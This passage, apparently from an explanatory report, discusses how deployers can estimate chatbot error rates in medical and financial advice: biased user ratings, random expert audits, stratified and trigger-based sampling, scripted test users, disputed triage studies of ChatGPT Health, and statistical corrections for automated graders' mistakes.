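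They tested the method on a public dataset in which GPT-4 had already scored every answer and about 62% counted as good. They hid the scores, simulated users who rated some of the answers, and tried to estimate the share of good answers from those ratings. In the main test, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond, and a plain average of the ratings gave 26%. Four versions of the statistical model without the extra knowledge were off by 22 to 33 percentage points, three too low and one too high. The version with the extra knowledge gave 55%.

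Across the bias strengths tested, the informed model was off by 4 to 13 points, while the plain average was off by 2.5 to 43. The plain average was more accurate only when satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond. In that case, the informed model was off by 12.5 points because it corrected for a bias that wasn't there.

These errors are small compared with those of the plain average but large for measuring an error rate of 4%. In 50 repeats of the main test, the model's 95% interval always contained the true value, but it was typically about 40 points wide. The simulated users rated about 17% of answers in the main test, many times the share rated in the Google study.

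A deployer would also need a sound way to estimate its own users' response rates. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating them from the ratings by assuming that about half of the answers are good, and argue that this is accurate enough when the true share is between 30% and 70%. In the invented example, where nearly 95% of users are satisfied, this method would imply that satisfied users rate more often than dissatisfied ones. Correcting the ratings for that difference would then just return the starting assumption that half are satisfied. A better method is to ask a small random sample of users for a rating, with enough encouragement that nearly all of them answer. Comparing their answers with the voluntary ratings would show who normally stays silent, and the request would hardly affect overall satisfaction because so few people would see it.

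### Errors that no reweighting can recover

In the simulation, every user who left a rating judged the answer correctly, so no bad answer got a thumbs-up. Real users do give bad answers a thumbs-up, and reweighting cannot correct for this, however much the deployer knows about response rates.

Suppose the deployer in the example learns the exact response rates. It can then divide the 260 thumbs-down by 5% and the 948 thumbs-up by 1% to find the true numbers of dissatisfied and satisfied users, 5,200 and 94,800. The resulting dissatisfaction rate of 5.2% is close to the 4% error rate only by coincidence. Of the 5,200 dissatisfied users, 4,800 had received a sound answer, and the 3,600 users who were misled without knowing it are among the satisfied.

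If users notice errors in 400 of 100,000 answers, the true number of wrong answers could be 800, 4,000 or 40,000, depending on whether users notice half of all errors, one in ten or one in a hundred. The ratings would be the same in each case, so the error rate could be 0.8%, 4% or 40%.

Changes in ratings over time are no easier to interpret. If the number of errors doubled to 8,000 and users still noticed one in ten, the deployer would receive 280 thumbs-down and 944 thumbs-up. The counts would be the same if errors stayed at 4,000 but a new warning label led users to notice one in five. Satisfaction would fall by the same small amount in both cases, even though the extra errors make users less safe and the label makes them safer.

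Reweighting uses the users who respond to represent similar users who don't. In the example, each dissatisfied user who leaves a rating can represent 19 others who stay silent. But someone who believes a wrong answer gives the same thumbs-up as someone who believes a right one, so reweighting can't separate the two. The deployer could adjust for this if it knew what share of errors users notice, but finding that out requires experts to review conversations and identify the errors users missed.

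Implicit feedback has the same limit. Nam and colleagues warn that a developer may be happy with code that is plausible but subtly wrong, or frustrated by a correct answer that is hard to understand. Developers can at least often learn from a compiler within seconds that something doesn't work, while people who ask about a pension rule usually get no such signal.

### What users know that automated graders miss

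User feedback has value because users know things that nobody else in the conversation knows, such as what they meant by the question and whether the advice worked when they tried it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) show in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that this information can reveal faults that software overlooks.

Researchers took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer, and asked language models to improve the answer, sometimes showing them the objection. A large model fixed the problem 89% of the time when it saw the objection and 70% of the time when it did not. For a small model, the rates were 53% and 26%.

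Next they looked at the cases where only the model that was given the feedback fixed the problem. An automated grader compared the two revisions without access to the user's objection. It should have rated the fixed revision higher every time, but it did so in only 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. In the rest, it rated the faulty revision higher or called a tie. A deployer that relied only on such a grader would miss some faults that its users had already pointed out.

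The figures from real conversations warrant some caution. A revision counted as fixing the problem if it did what the user had asked, which favors any model that could read the request and assumes the user was right. When people checked a sample of these judgments, they agreed only weakly with the software, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A second experiment avoids most of these problems. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by deleting an essential detail, so they knew exactly what was wrong. Agreement between people and the software was much better, at 0.81. Feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. The grader chose the corrected revision in 54.6% of the large model's decisive cases, little better than chance, and in 80.9% of the small model's.

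But the feedback in this experiment came from a model that had the error's location. The result therefore shows how valuable an objection is once somebody has noticed the error, but not how often users would notice it. Even among real objections, software classified only 48% as raising a point that would matter to everyone who asked the same question. It classified the others as personal, like a request to make a pasta recipe vegan.

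Deployers can learn more by reading what users write than by reducing it to a score. One message that explains why a tax deadline is wrong is more useful than hundreds of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Like a pharmacist's report, it can lead a reviewer to other answers with the same fault, and the reviewer can also use it to specify what an automated grader should look for. Asking users after a thumbs-down whether the answer was wrong, unclear or just unwelcome would also help separate the 20 errors in the example from the 240 sound answers, although some users would pick the wrong reason.

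### Asking a random sample of users later

The deployer can also choose whom to ask, and wait until they have had time to find out whether the advice was any good. It would select conversations at random as they happen and contact those users some days later, whether or not they had complained, left a rating or returned. The questions should be about events, because a user who couldn't judge the answer on Monday may be no better at judging it on Friday:

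- Did you do what the answer suggested, wholly or in part?
- Did you check it with anyone, and what did they tell you?
- Have you learned anything since that contradicts it?
- What happened afterwards?

Researchers already ask people about AI advice in this way. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses a trial of AI career guidance that used short daily surveys and another survey a month later. People who had talked to the AI finished the programme less committed to their career plans than people who had written in a journal. Chat logs alone would probably not have revealed that difference.

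Together with expert review of the same conversations, the replies would show the deployer some of what happens between an answer and any harm, which it cannot otherwise see. Suppose it contacts 10,000 users and 3,000 reply. At a 4% error rate, about 120 of those who reply will have received a wrong answer. If 36 of them followed it, the deployer can estimate that users act on 30% of errors, give or take about 8 percentage points. It can then ask how many of the 36 had help from a pharmacist or an accountant before any damage was done. Cases in which the user had no help and came to no harm are no-harm events, which almost never appear in any other source.

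Not everyone will reply, and those who do may be unusual. But the deployer knows whom it contacted, so it can compare the conversations of people who replied with those of people who didn't. It can also calculate how much the missing replies could change the result. If 600 of 1,000 users reply and 60 have learned something that contradicts the answer, the share for all 1,000 is between 6% (if none of the other 400 have) and 46% (if all of them have). That range is wide, but the same calculation for the 1,208 voluntary ratings puts the share of dissatisfied users between 0.3% and 99%. Raising the reply rate narrows the range, so it is better to follow up with a small sample, using reminders and perhaps a payment, than to send one message to everybody.

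The timing of follow-up messages should depend on the subject. A week may be long enough for a question about a cold remedy, but a mistake on a tax return might not surface for a year, by which time the user may have forgotten the conversation. Some users will never find out that the answer was wrong, so deployers still need expert review to measure the error rate. They also can't contact people who used the system without an account. They should get permission in advance, because a message about last week's question could reveal an illness or a debt to someone else who sees the user's phone.

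If reviewers discover during the wait that a user has received a dangerous answer, the deployer has to warn that person immediately. The warning turns what might have been an injury or a no-harm event into a near miss. The deployer should record these cases separately because they no longer show what users would have done without the warning.

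## Auditing a random sample of conversations

A deployer can measure its error rate directly by randomly sampling conversations from its records and having experts check the answers. The result doesn't depend on whether anyone noticed an error, complained or came to harm, because every conversation is equally likely to be selected.

The sample need not be enormous, because its margin of error depends on how many conversations the experts read and very little on how many the deployer handles. A sample of 2,000 gives about the same margin for a service with a million conversations as for one with a billion.

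### From a list of conversations to an error rate

The auditors first have to decide whether to count errors per answer or per conversation. The two rates can differ widely because a conversation may contain several answers and errors tend to cluster. In *THREADMED-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) put real patients' questions and follow-ups from an online forum to five language models. By the third question, the share of wrong answers had roughly tripled, and one wrong answer made another 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely. Suppose 1,000 conversations contain four answers each, and 40 of the 4,000 answers (1%) are wrong. If the errors fall in 40 different conversations, 4% of conversations contain an error, but if they fall in ten, only 1% do.

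A third figure is the share of users affected. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) analysed 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model rated about one conversation in five as high-risk, but more than half of the users in each country had at least one high-risk conversation.

The donated conversations date from December 2022 to February 2026. The high-risk share rose with each main version of ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, so the overall figure doesn't describe any single version. A deployer that replaces its model halfway through a quarter should therefore estimate the error rate separately for each half.

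A computer draws the sample from a complete list of the period's advice conversations. Staff should not replace conversations that look dull or hard to judge, because their error rate may differ from that of the others. If software selects the advice conversations, someone should also check a sample of those it left out, since a request for a bread recipe, for example, may really be a question about a wheat allergy.

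To guard against outcome bias, reviewers should not see the user's rating or any complaint, and should judge each answer before reading the next message. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar rule in a test built from the records of 405 patients. At each stage of care, the models received only the evidence available at that point, and the grading criteria relied on the same evidence.

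Two experts should review each conversation independently, and a third should settle their disagreements. Suppose a single reviewer misses one error in five and wrongly faults one sound answer in fifty. If the true error rate is 4%, this reviewer would report 5.1%, and more than a third of the reported errors would be false alarms. If a second reviewer makes mistakes at the same rates, independently of the first, both will fault only one sound answer in 2,500, so nearly all the false alarms will go to the third expert, but both will still miss one error in 25.

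Reviewers also grade the harm each error could plausibly have caused. They have to look for omissions as well as false statements. *First, do NOHARM*, a 2025 test of AI systems on medical cases, found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Most of these errors were omissions. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues gave physicians separate labels for missing facts and missing questions. The second label would apply if a parent said a child had passed out while playing sport and the chatbot asked nothing that might reveal a heart problem.

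If the experts find 80 errors in 2,000 conversations, the estimated error rate is 4%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 2,000), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 3.1% to 4.9%. For a deployer with a million conversations, that is 31,000 to 49,000 errors, and it might have heard about one of them. If ten of the 80 errors were severe, the estimated rate of severe errors would be 0.5%, with an interval of about 0.2% to 0.9%. Estimating the rate of much rarer errors requires bigger samples or other methods.

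### An audit of a mental health chatbot

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of Ash, a mental health chatbot, to find out whether users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm received crisis resources, such as a hotline number. Four of the paper's six authors work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI.

The audit covered 20,000 randomly chosen conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December. A language model checked each one four times for signs of risk. When it flagged a conversation that Ash's own safety software had missed, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement. The psychologists confirmed signs of risk in 80 conversations. Ash had given crisis resources in all but three of them.

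The three failures make up 0.015% of the 20,000 conversations, 0.38% of the 800 that the language model flagged, and 3.75% of the 80 that the safety software missed and the psychologists confirmed. The paper emphasises the 0.38% figure, but many of those 800 conversations were false alarms or cases in which the safety software had already shown the user a banner with crisis resources.

These figures exclude conversations that the language model failed to flag, so the researchers drew another 600 at random from the 20,000 and had clinicians review them without seeing the software's results. Six of the 600 showed signs of risk, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. Finding no failures in 600 conversations puts an upper limit of about 0.5% on the share of all conversations in which a user at risk gets no help. But because only six conversations showed signs of risk, Ash's failure rate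 in such conversations is much less certain, with a 95% interval of 0% to 46%.

### Sampling some topics more heavily

A simple random sample contains few conversations on any one topic. If 5% of conversations are about drug doses, a sample of 2,000 will include only about 100 of them. The deployer can learn more by dividing its traffic into strata, such as dose questions and everything else, and drawing a separate random sample from each.

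Suppose a deployer with a million conversations reviews 1,000 of the 50,000 about doses and 1,000 of the other 950,000. Reviewers find 120 errors in the first group and 36 in the second. The raw error rate of 156 in 2,000, or 7.8%, is too high because dose conversations make up half the sample but only 5% of all conversations.

To correct this, the deployer weights each reviewed conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection. A dose conversation had a one in 50 chance, so it stands for 50 conversations. Any other had a one in 950 chance and stands for 950. The estimated number of errors is therefore 120 × 50 + 36 × 950 = 40,200, which gives an error rate of 4.0%. In general,

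error rate ≈ (total weight of the errors) ÷ (total weight of all reviewed conversations)

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2026 study of language models that work with code, uses a formula of this kind because it remains stable when some cases are far more likely to be selected than others.

The interval for the overall rate is about 2.9% to 5.1%, slightly wider than a simple random sample of the same size would give. But the deployer learns that 12% of its dose answers are wrong, give or take 2 points. With only 100 dose conversations, the margin would have been more than 6 points.

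The correction can be large. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, oversampled add-ons that included scripts. In its raw sample, 38.7% of the add-ons had flaws, but weighting reduced the estimate to 27.3%.

Poorly chosen strata waste some of the reviewers' time, but the estimate is still sound because its validity comes from random sampling within each group and from the weights. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), for example, groups a model's answers by the model's stated confidence, which can be a poor guide to whether it is right, and the estimate is still valid. A conversation with no chance of selection is a bigger problem, because no weighting of the others can represent it.

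### Triggers for extra reviews

Hospital reviewers use triggers, such as an order for an antidote, to find charts worth reading closely. A conversation log offers its own clues:

- The user comes back with worse symptoms.
- The user says that a pharmacist, accountant or lawyer disagreed.
- The system contradicts something it said earlier.
- The answer contains a dose outside the usual range.
- The user mentions a classic sign of an emergency, and the answer doesn't recommend urgent care.

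Software can search every conversation for these clues. Reviewing the conversations it flags is an efficient way to find errors, but their error rate is far higher than that of ordinary traffic. The deployer can still get an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate if it treats flagged and unflagged conversations as two strata and samples both, as in this invented example.

| | Triggered | Not triggered |
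| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Conversations reviewed | 500 | 1,500 |
| Errors found | 150 | 52 |
| Conversations each one stands for | 40 | about 653 |
| Estimated errors | 6,000 | about 34,000 |

The total is about 40,000 errors, or 4%, with an interval of 3.1% to 4.9%. This estimate is as precise as one from a simple random sample of 2,000, but the reviewers found 202 errors to learn from instead of about 80. If they had read only triggered conversations, they would have missed the group that contains 85% of the errors and could not have estimated how many it held.

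*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) uses a similar design to classify administrative texts. Three language models vote on each text, and the pattern of votes determines its stratum. People then check a sample from every stratum, including those where the models all agree, because they can all be wrong.

Some triggers depend on what the user does later, so the deployer should wait a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, before sorting conversations into strata. Reviewers shouldn't know which conversations had a trigger, because that could sway them, just as knowing about a complaint could.

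### What a transcript leaves out

If a user with back pain asks about ibuprofen and doesn't mention taking warfarin, neither the chatbot nor the auditor knows about it. Such facts can change how risky an answer is. For 5,657 of the donated conversations, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used software to build a profile of the user from earlier chats, then had the language model rate the answers again using the profile. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, depending on the country, and about one in four conversations that had looked safe were now rated high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed the most, since fasting or heavy lifting may be fine for most people but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or recent surgery.

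Such an answer was an error only if ChatGPT had access to the earlier chats or should have asked about the user's health. Auditors should therefore see exactly the information the system had, including any stored memory of the user.

A language model produced the ratings. One researcher read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each, but nobody checked for risky answers that the model had passed. The participants were paid online workers who had chosen to share their chats, and those with usable profiles had riskier conversations than average to begin with.

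Privacy limits audits too. In that study, a program on the participants' own computers removed names and email addresses before they uploaded anything. Removing personal details can also remove a fact the reviewer needs, such as where the user lives when that decides which tax rule applies. The Ash audit included only users who had agreed to share their data for research. These users may differ from those who refused, so a random sample of them can't be assumed to represent all users.

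The biggest cost is expert time. At ten minutes a conversation, two reviewers who each read all 2,000 conversations would need about 670 hours in total. Draelos and colleagues could afford only one physician per question to evaluate their 888 chatbot answers. Stamatis and colleagues initially sent clinicians every conversation that the safety software had missed and the language model had flagged in at least one of four checks. By December they required three flags, because the clinicians could not keep up. A deployer with a small budget would do better to sample fewer conversations and accept a wider interval. At a 4% error rate, 500 conversations would give an interval of 2.3% to 5.7%.

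### When experts disagree

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response to a user in distress was desirable. The psychologists in the Ash audit agreed 97% of the time, but they had an easier task. They judged only whether a conversation showed signs of risk and whether Ash had given crisis resources, not whether its reply was good.

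A high rate of agreement between reviewers can be misleading when errors are rare. If two reviewers each labelled 4% of answers as errors purely at random, they would still agree on about 92% of answers, because both would label most answers as correct. Agreement on the answers that at least one reviewer labelled as an error is more informative.

Reviewers sometimes disagree about how much a mistake matters. The adjudication form in *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of reviewers' disagreements about medical chatbot answers, separates false information that would hinder the patient from inaccuracies too minor to matter. This distinction may help two experts who agree that a figure is slightly off see that they disagree only about whether the error is important.

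Other disagreements will remain, and the deployer can report them. Suppose both reviewers identified 50 of the 80 errors, and the other 30 were counted as errors because the third expert agreed with the one reviewer who objected. In another 40 cases, one reviewer objected but the third expert judged the answer sound. The deployer could then report an error rate of 4%, and add that it would be 2.5% counting only the errors both reviewers identified and 6% if one reviewer's objection were enough. This range reflects differences in professional judgment, so reading more conversations would not remove it.

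### Scripted test users

Medical researchers have worked around missing facts by sending doctors patients whose facts the researchers already know. In *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care* (Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver, 2010), actors posed as patients and followed scripts that contained hints of a complication. They made 399 unannounced visits to 111 internists in Chicago and Milwaukee, according to a news report on the study (Moyer, 2010). Doctors produced an error-free plan in 73% of visits when the case had no complication, 22% when it depended on something in the patient's life, such as money or caring duties, and 9% when there was a medical complication as well.

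In *Physicians Perform Poorly When Patients Need Special Care*, from the University of Illinois Chicago, Weiner gives the example of a patient whose diabetes is out of control because he has lost his insurance and can't afford his medicine. A doctor who prescribes a higher dose is following the standard protocol, so someone who read the chart would probably see nothing wrong, but the plan won't work for this patient.

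Charts can also be inaccurate. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020) had actors pose as patients and secretly record 217 visits to doctors and nurse practitioners. The clinicians had agreed to take part but didn't know which patients were actors. In the first round of visits, about 18% of the chart entries the researchers checked recorded something the clinician had not done. A chatbot's log doesn't have this problem, but as with a chart, a reviewer may not be able to tell that a fact is missing from it.

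The equivalent for AI is a scripted test user, an account that a person or a program operates with facts fixed in advance. For example, the user asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain and mentions warfarin only if the chatbot asks about other medicines. The tester knows that a safe answer must include either that question or a warning about blood thinners. The deployer can repeat the conversation with different wording to measure how often the chatbot gives a safe answer, or change a single fact, such as the user's age, to see whether the advice changes as it should.

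*SAFE-Teen* (2026) applies this idea to mental health. Clinicians wrote the cases, a second clinician reviewed each one, and simulated teenagers then talked to chatbots for up to 20 exchanges. The test could not reproduce the effects of months of use, and no real teenagers checked whether the simulated ones sounded realistic. Reiter has a similar doubt about studies in which people pretend to be patients, because real patients care much more about the answer and probably bring their own knowledge and preconceptions.

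Scripted users measure how a system handles a situation, but not how often that situation arises. In Weiner's study every visit contained an opportunity for error, so its failure rates don't apply to ordinary practice. A deployer could get the missing figure from a survey. If 3% of people who ask about ibuprofen take a blood thinner, and the chatbot fails to protect 40% of the scripted users who do, then about 12 in every 1,000 people who ask get an answer that is unsafe for them, though their transcripts would look like everyone else's.

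### Why test scores are not error rates

Companies and researchers regularly publish the results of tests on fixed sets of questions. These scores are useful for comparing systems, but the questions are not a random sample of what users ask. For example, OpenAI scored an updated GPT-5 model as 91% compliant with its standards on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI had picked examples that were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic, so the score does not show that ChatGPT mishandled 9% of such conversations in practice.

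A test's mix of questions can greatly change the error rate it measures. Suppose a system mishandles half of all emergencies and 2% of everything else. It would fail 26% of the time on a test in which half the cases are emergencies. If one in 200 of the deployer's real conversations is an emergency, the system's error rate on that traffic would be about 2.2%.

Even tests of the same skill can give very different results. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* examined chatbots' answers to questions about breathing problems, including how often they under-triaged, or advised less urgent care than the patient needed. In high-risk cases, the under-triage rate was 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 and 22% for Grok 4.1. An earlier test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, found a rate of 52% for emergencies.

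### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

That figure comes from Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Physicians wrote 60 short case descriptions, and the researchers submitted each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex, or whether a friend had said the symptoms were nothing serious. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. In emergencies, it chose a less urgent level in 33 of 64 answers (51.6%).

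Those 64 answers came from only four case descriptions, two of a severe asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each illness appeared once with test results and once without. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures, and in all 33 ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In a separate set of 128 answers about textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis, it never understated the urgency. The 51.6% failure rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often it fails in emergencies in general.

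OpenAI told Pulse, a British publication for doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service. The study's instructions told the chatbot to give its verdict as a single letter, even if it would normally ask a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this might have suppressed more careful, conditional advice. But they argue that real users would probably get worse results, because users describe their symptoms less completely.

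In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format mattered. They gave the original cases to six leading models, varying the wording of the question and the form of the answer. They could not include ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region. The results for the four emergency cases were as follows.

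| Wording of the question | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | One of four levels, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| A patient's own words | Free text | 50% |
| A patient's own words | One letter only | 21% |

The measured failure rate ranged from 17% to 50% with the same models and the same medical facts. In free text, every answer scored as a failure fell in the category for care within 24 to 48 hours. Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. Two language models had to turn that advice into one of the four levels, and they scored the main recommendation without its conditions.

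The format did not always change the result in the same direction. In an earlier experiment by the same group, three of five models recommended emergency care for an asthma case no more than 24% of the time when they had to pick a letter, but every time when they could answer freely. An earlier version of the paper concluded that natural conversation rescues the models' performance, but the current version withdraws that claim. Each format also produced a new answer, so the experiment can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

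One failure persisted in every format. When the asthma case came without test results, most answers did not send the patient to the emergency department immediately. This may not be an error, because a physician who reviewed some of the answers did not agree that the case required it. But Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay in the cases that ChatGPT Health got wrong. If the physician is right, much of the original 51.6% comes from a disputed answer key.

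The replication weakens the headline figure but doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want future tests to let the model ask questions, with the patient's replies scripted in advance, much as they were for the unannounced actors. To find out how often real emergencies get the wrong advice, a deployer would have to sample actual conversations about urgent symptoms and read them to the end.

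### A trial with a physician watching

Google instead supervised every conversation with AMIE, an experimental system that interviews patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested it with 100 real patients of a Boston clinic, who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each session live on a shared screen and had to step in if anyone seemed at risk of harm, if the AI seriously upset the patient, or if the patient asked to stop.

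The physicians did not stop any of the sessions. In three of them, they corrected AMIE or added safety information. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third case, AMIE had placed a past operation in the future, and the physician corrected the date.

Three sessions in 100 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 8.5%, which applies only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already established that none of them needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The patients also knew that a doctor was supervising. Halfway through, the researchers replaced AMIE's underlying model with a faster one, so the result combines two slightly different systems.

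The trial provided information that a conversation log lacks. The supervising physician could ask the patient about anything AMIE had missed, and eight weeks later other doctors checked the medical records for the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of possibilities included that diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointments. The interviews also showed that the clinic had recorded the wrong reason for two other people's bookings. The researchers excluded both, one because of a concern related to pregnancy and the other because of a mental health problem.

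## Automated graders and how to correct for their mistakes

A physician can watch 100 conversations live, and two experts can read 2,000 transcripts, but a million conversations at ten minutes each would keep one reviewer busy for more than 80 working years. Deployers therefore use automated graders, which are language models or simpler classifiers that label each conversation as erroneous or sound. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for example, describes using language models to grade the company's safety tests. A grader can label every conversation on the day it happens, so a deployer can compare topics or notice a sudden change.

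Graders make mistakes too, so the share of answers they flag is not the error rate. When errors are rare, even a good grader's flags are mostly false alarms, because it has so many more sound answers to mislabel. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In a million answers, it would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
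| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Sound answers | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The grader flags 1.09% of the answers, nearly 11 times the true error rate, and only 8% of its flags are right. The flagged answers are still a good place to look for errors, since a reviewer would find an error about 80 times as often there as in randomly chosen answers.

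### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An analyst who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can work back from the flagged share to the error rate. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model graders. The derivation, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also sets out, starts from the fact that every flag is either a detected error or a false alarm:

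flagged share = error rate × sensitivity + (1 − error rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the error rate gives

flagged share = error rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the error rate gives

error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 ÷ 0.89 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. It also recovers the 4% error rate of the earlier system, where a grader with 95% specificity flagged 8.4% of conversations: (0.084 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.85 = 0.04.

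For rare errors, the corrected estimate depends heavily on the assumed specificity. Suppose the true specificity is 98.9% and the analyst assumes 99%. The grader flags 1.19% of answers, and the formula gives an error rate of 0.21%, double the true figure. If the true specificity were 99.1%, the formula would give a negative error rate, which is impossible. False alarms make up more than 90% of the flags, so a small mistake in estimating them is as large as the whole error rate. At a 4% error rate, the same 0.1-point mistake changes the estimate only from 4% to 4.1%.

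Avoiding such a slip takes a lot of expert work. To measure the specificity to within 0.1 points, experts would have to check about 38,000 sound answers, and the corrected error rate would still be uncertain by about 0.11 points. If they drew those answers at random, they would also find about 38 errors, and counting those would give the error rate to within about 0.03 points without the grader.

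The formula also becomes unstable when its denominator, Youden's J, is small. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags wrong and sound answers equally often. As J shrinks, any mistake in the flagged share or the specificity has a larger effect on the result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, advises treating every estimate with more caution when J is low, whichever correction the analyst uses.

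A grader's accuracy can change when a deployer updates its chatbot, so accuracy figures measured on the old version may give a wrong error rate for the new one. Suppose an update lowers the chatbot's error rate from 4% to 3%, but its more cautious style leads the grader to flag more correct answers, which reduces the grader's specificity from 95% to 93%. The grader flags 9.5% of the new answers, and the formula with the old figures gives an error rate of 5.3%, so the deployer would wrongly conclude that the update had made the chatbot worse.

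Fiedler found a real case of this kind when two language models graded answers by two others, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to a standard set of exam questions. On the biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. In one biology comparison that used the same accuracy figures for both models, the corrected estimate ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking that the difference is small before using the same figures for both. That check needs expert labels for every model, which removes much of the saving.

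### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, *prediction-powered inference*, doesn't require knowing the grader's sensitivity or specificity. Statisticians introduced it under that name in 2023, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that its basic formula matches the "difference estimator" from survey research.

1. The grader labels all million conversations and flags 45,600, or 4.56%.
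2. The deployer draws 2,000 conversations at random, and experts review them as in an ordinary audit, without seeing the grader's labels. They find 86 errors, or 4.3%.
3. The deployer looks up the grader's labels for the same 2,000 conversations. The grader flagged 98 of them, or 4.9%, so the experts' figure is 0.6 points lower.
4. The deployer adds this gap to the flagged share for all traffic: 4.56% − 0.6 points = 3.96%.

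In general,

error rate ≈ share flagged in all traffic + (share of the sample that experts call errors − share of the sample that the grader flags)

In this example, the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of errors than all traffic. The expert labels alone could not show this, but the grader flagged a larger share of the sample than of all traffic, so the method lowers the estimate. The 95% interval is about 3.4% to 4.5%, compared with 3.4% to 5.2% from the expert labels alone.

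Because the sample is random, the estimate is right on average however bad the grader is. If the grader flags too much, it also does so in the sample, so correcting for the gap between its ratings and the experts' removes the excess on average. But a bad grader's mistakes add chance variation to that gap, which can make the estimate less precise. With enough mistakes, the interval becomes wider than one based on the experts' ratings alone.

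A tuned version of the method reduces this problem by multiplying both of the grader's shares by a weight. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. The table shows how many expert labels without a grader would match 2,000 expert labels with one, assuming the grader has labelled far more conversations than the experts.

| True error rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Equivalent labels, weight of 1 | Equivalent labels, best weight |
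| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 90% | 99% | 5,660 | 6,640 |
| 4% | 90% | 95% | 1,530 | 3,130 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% | 200 | 2,160 |

The grader more than triples the value of the experts' work in the first row but adds at most 8% in the last, because there false alarms outnumber its few correct flags. Without tuning, using the grader in that last case would make 2,000 expert labels no more informative than 200.

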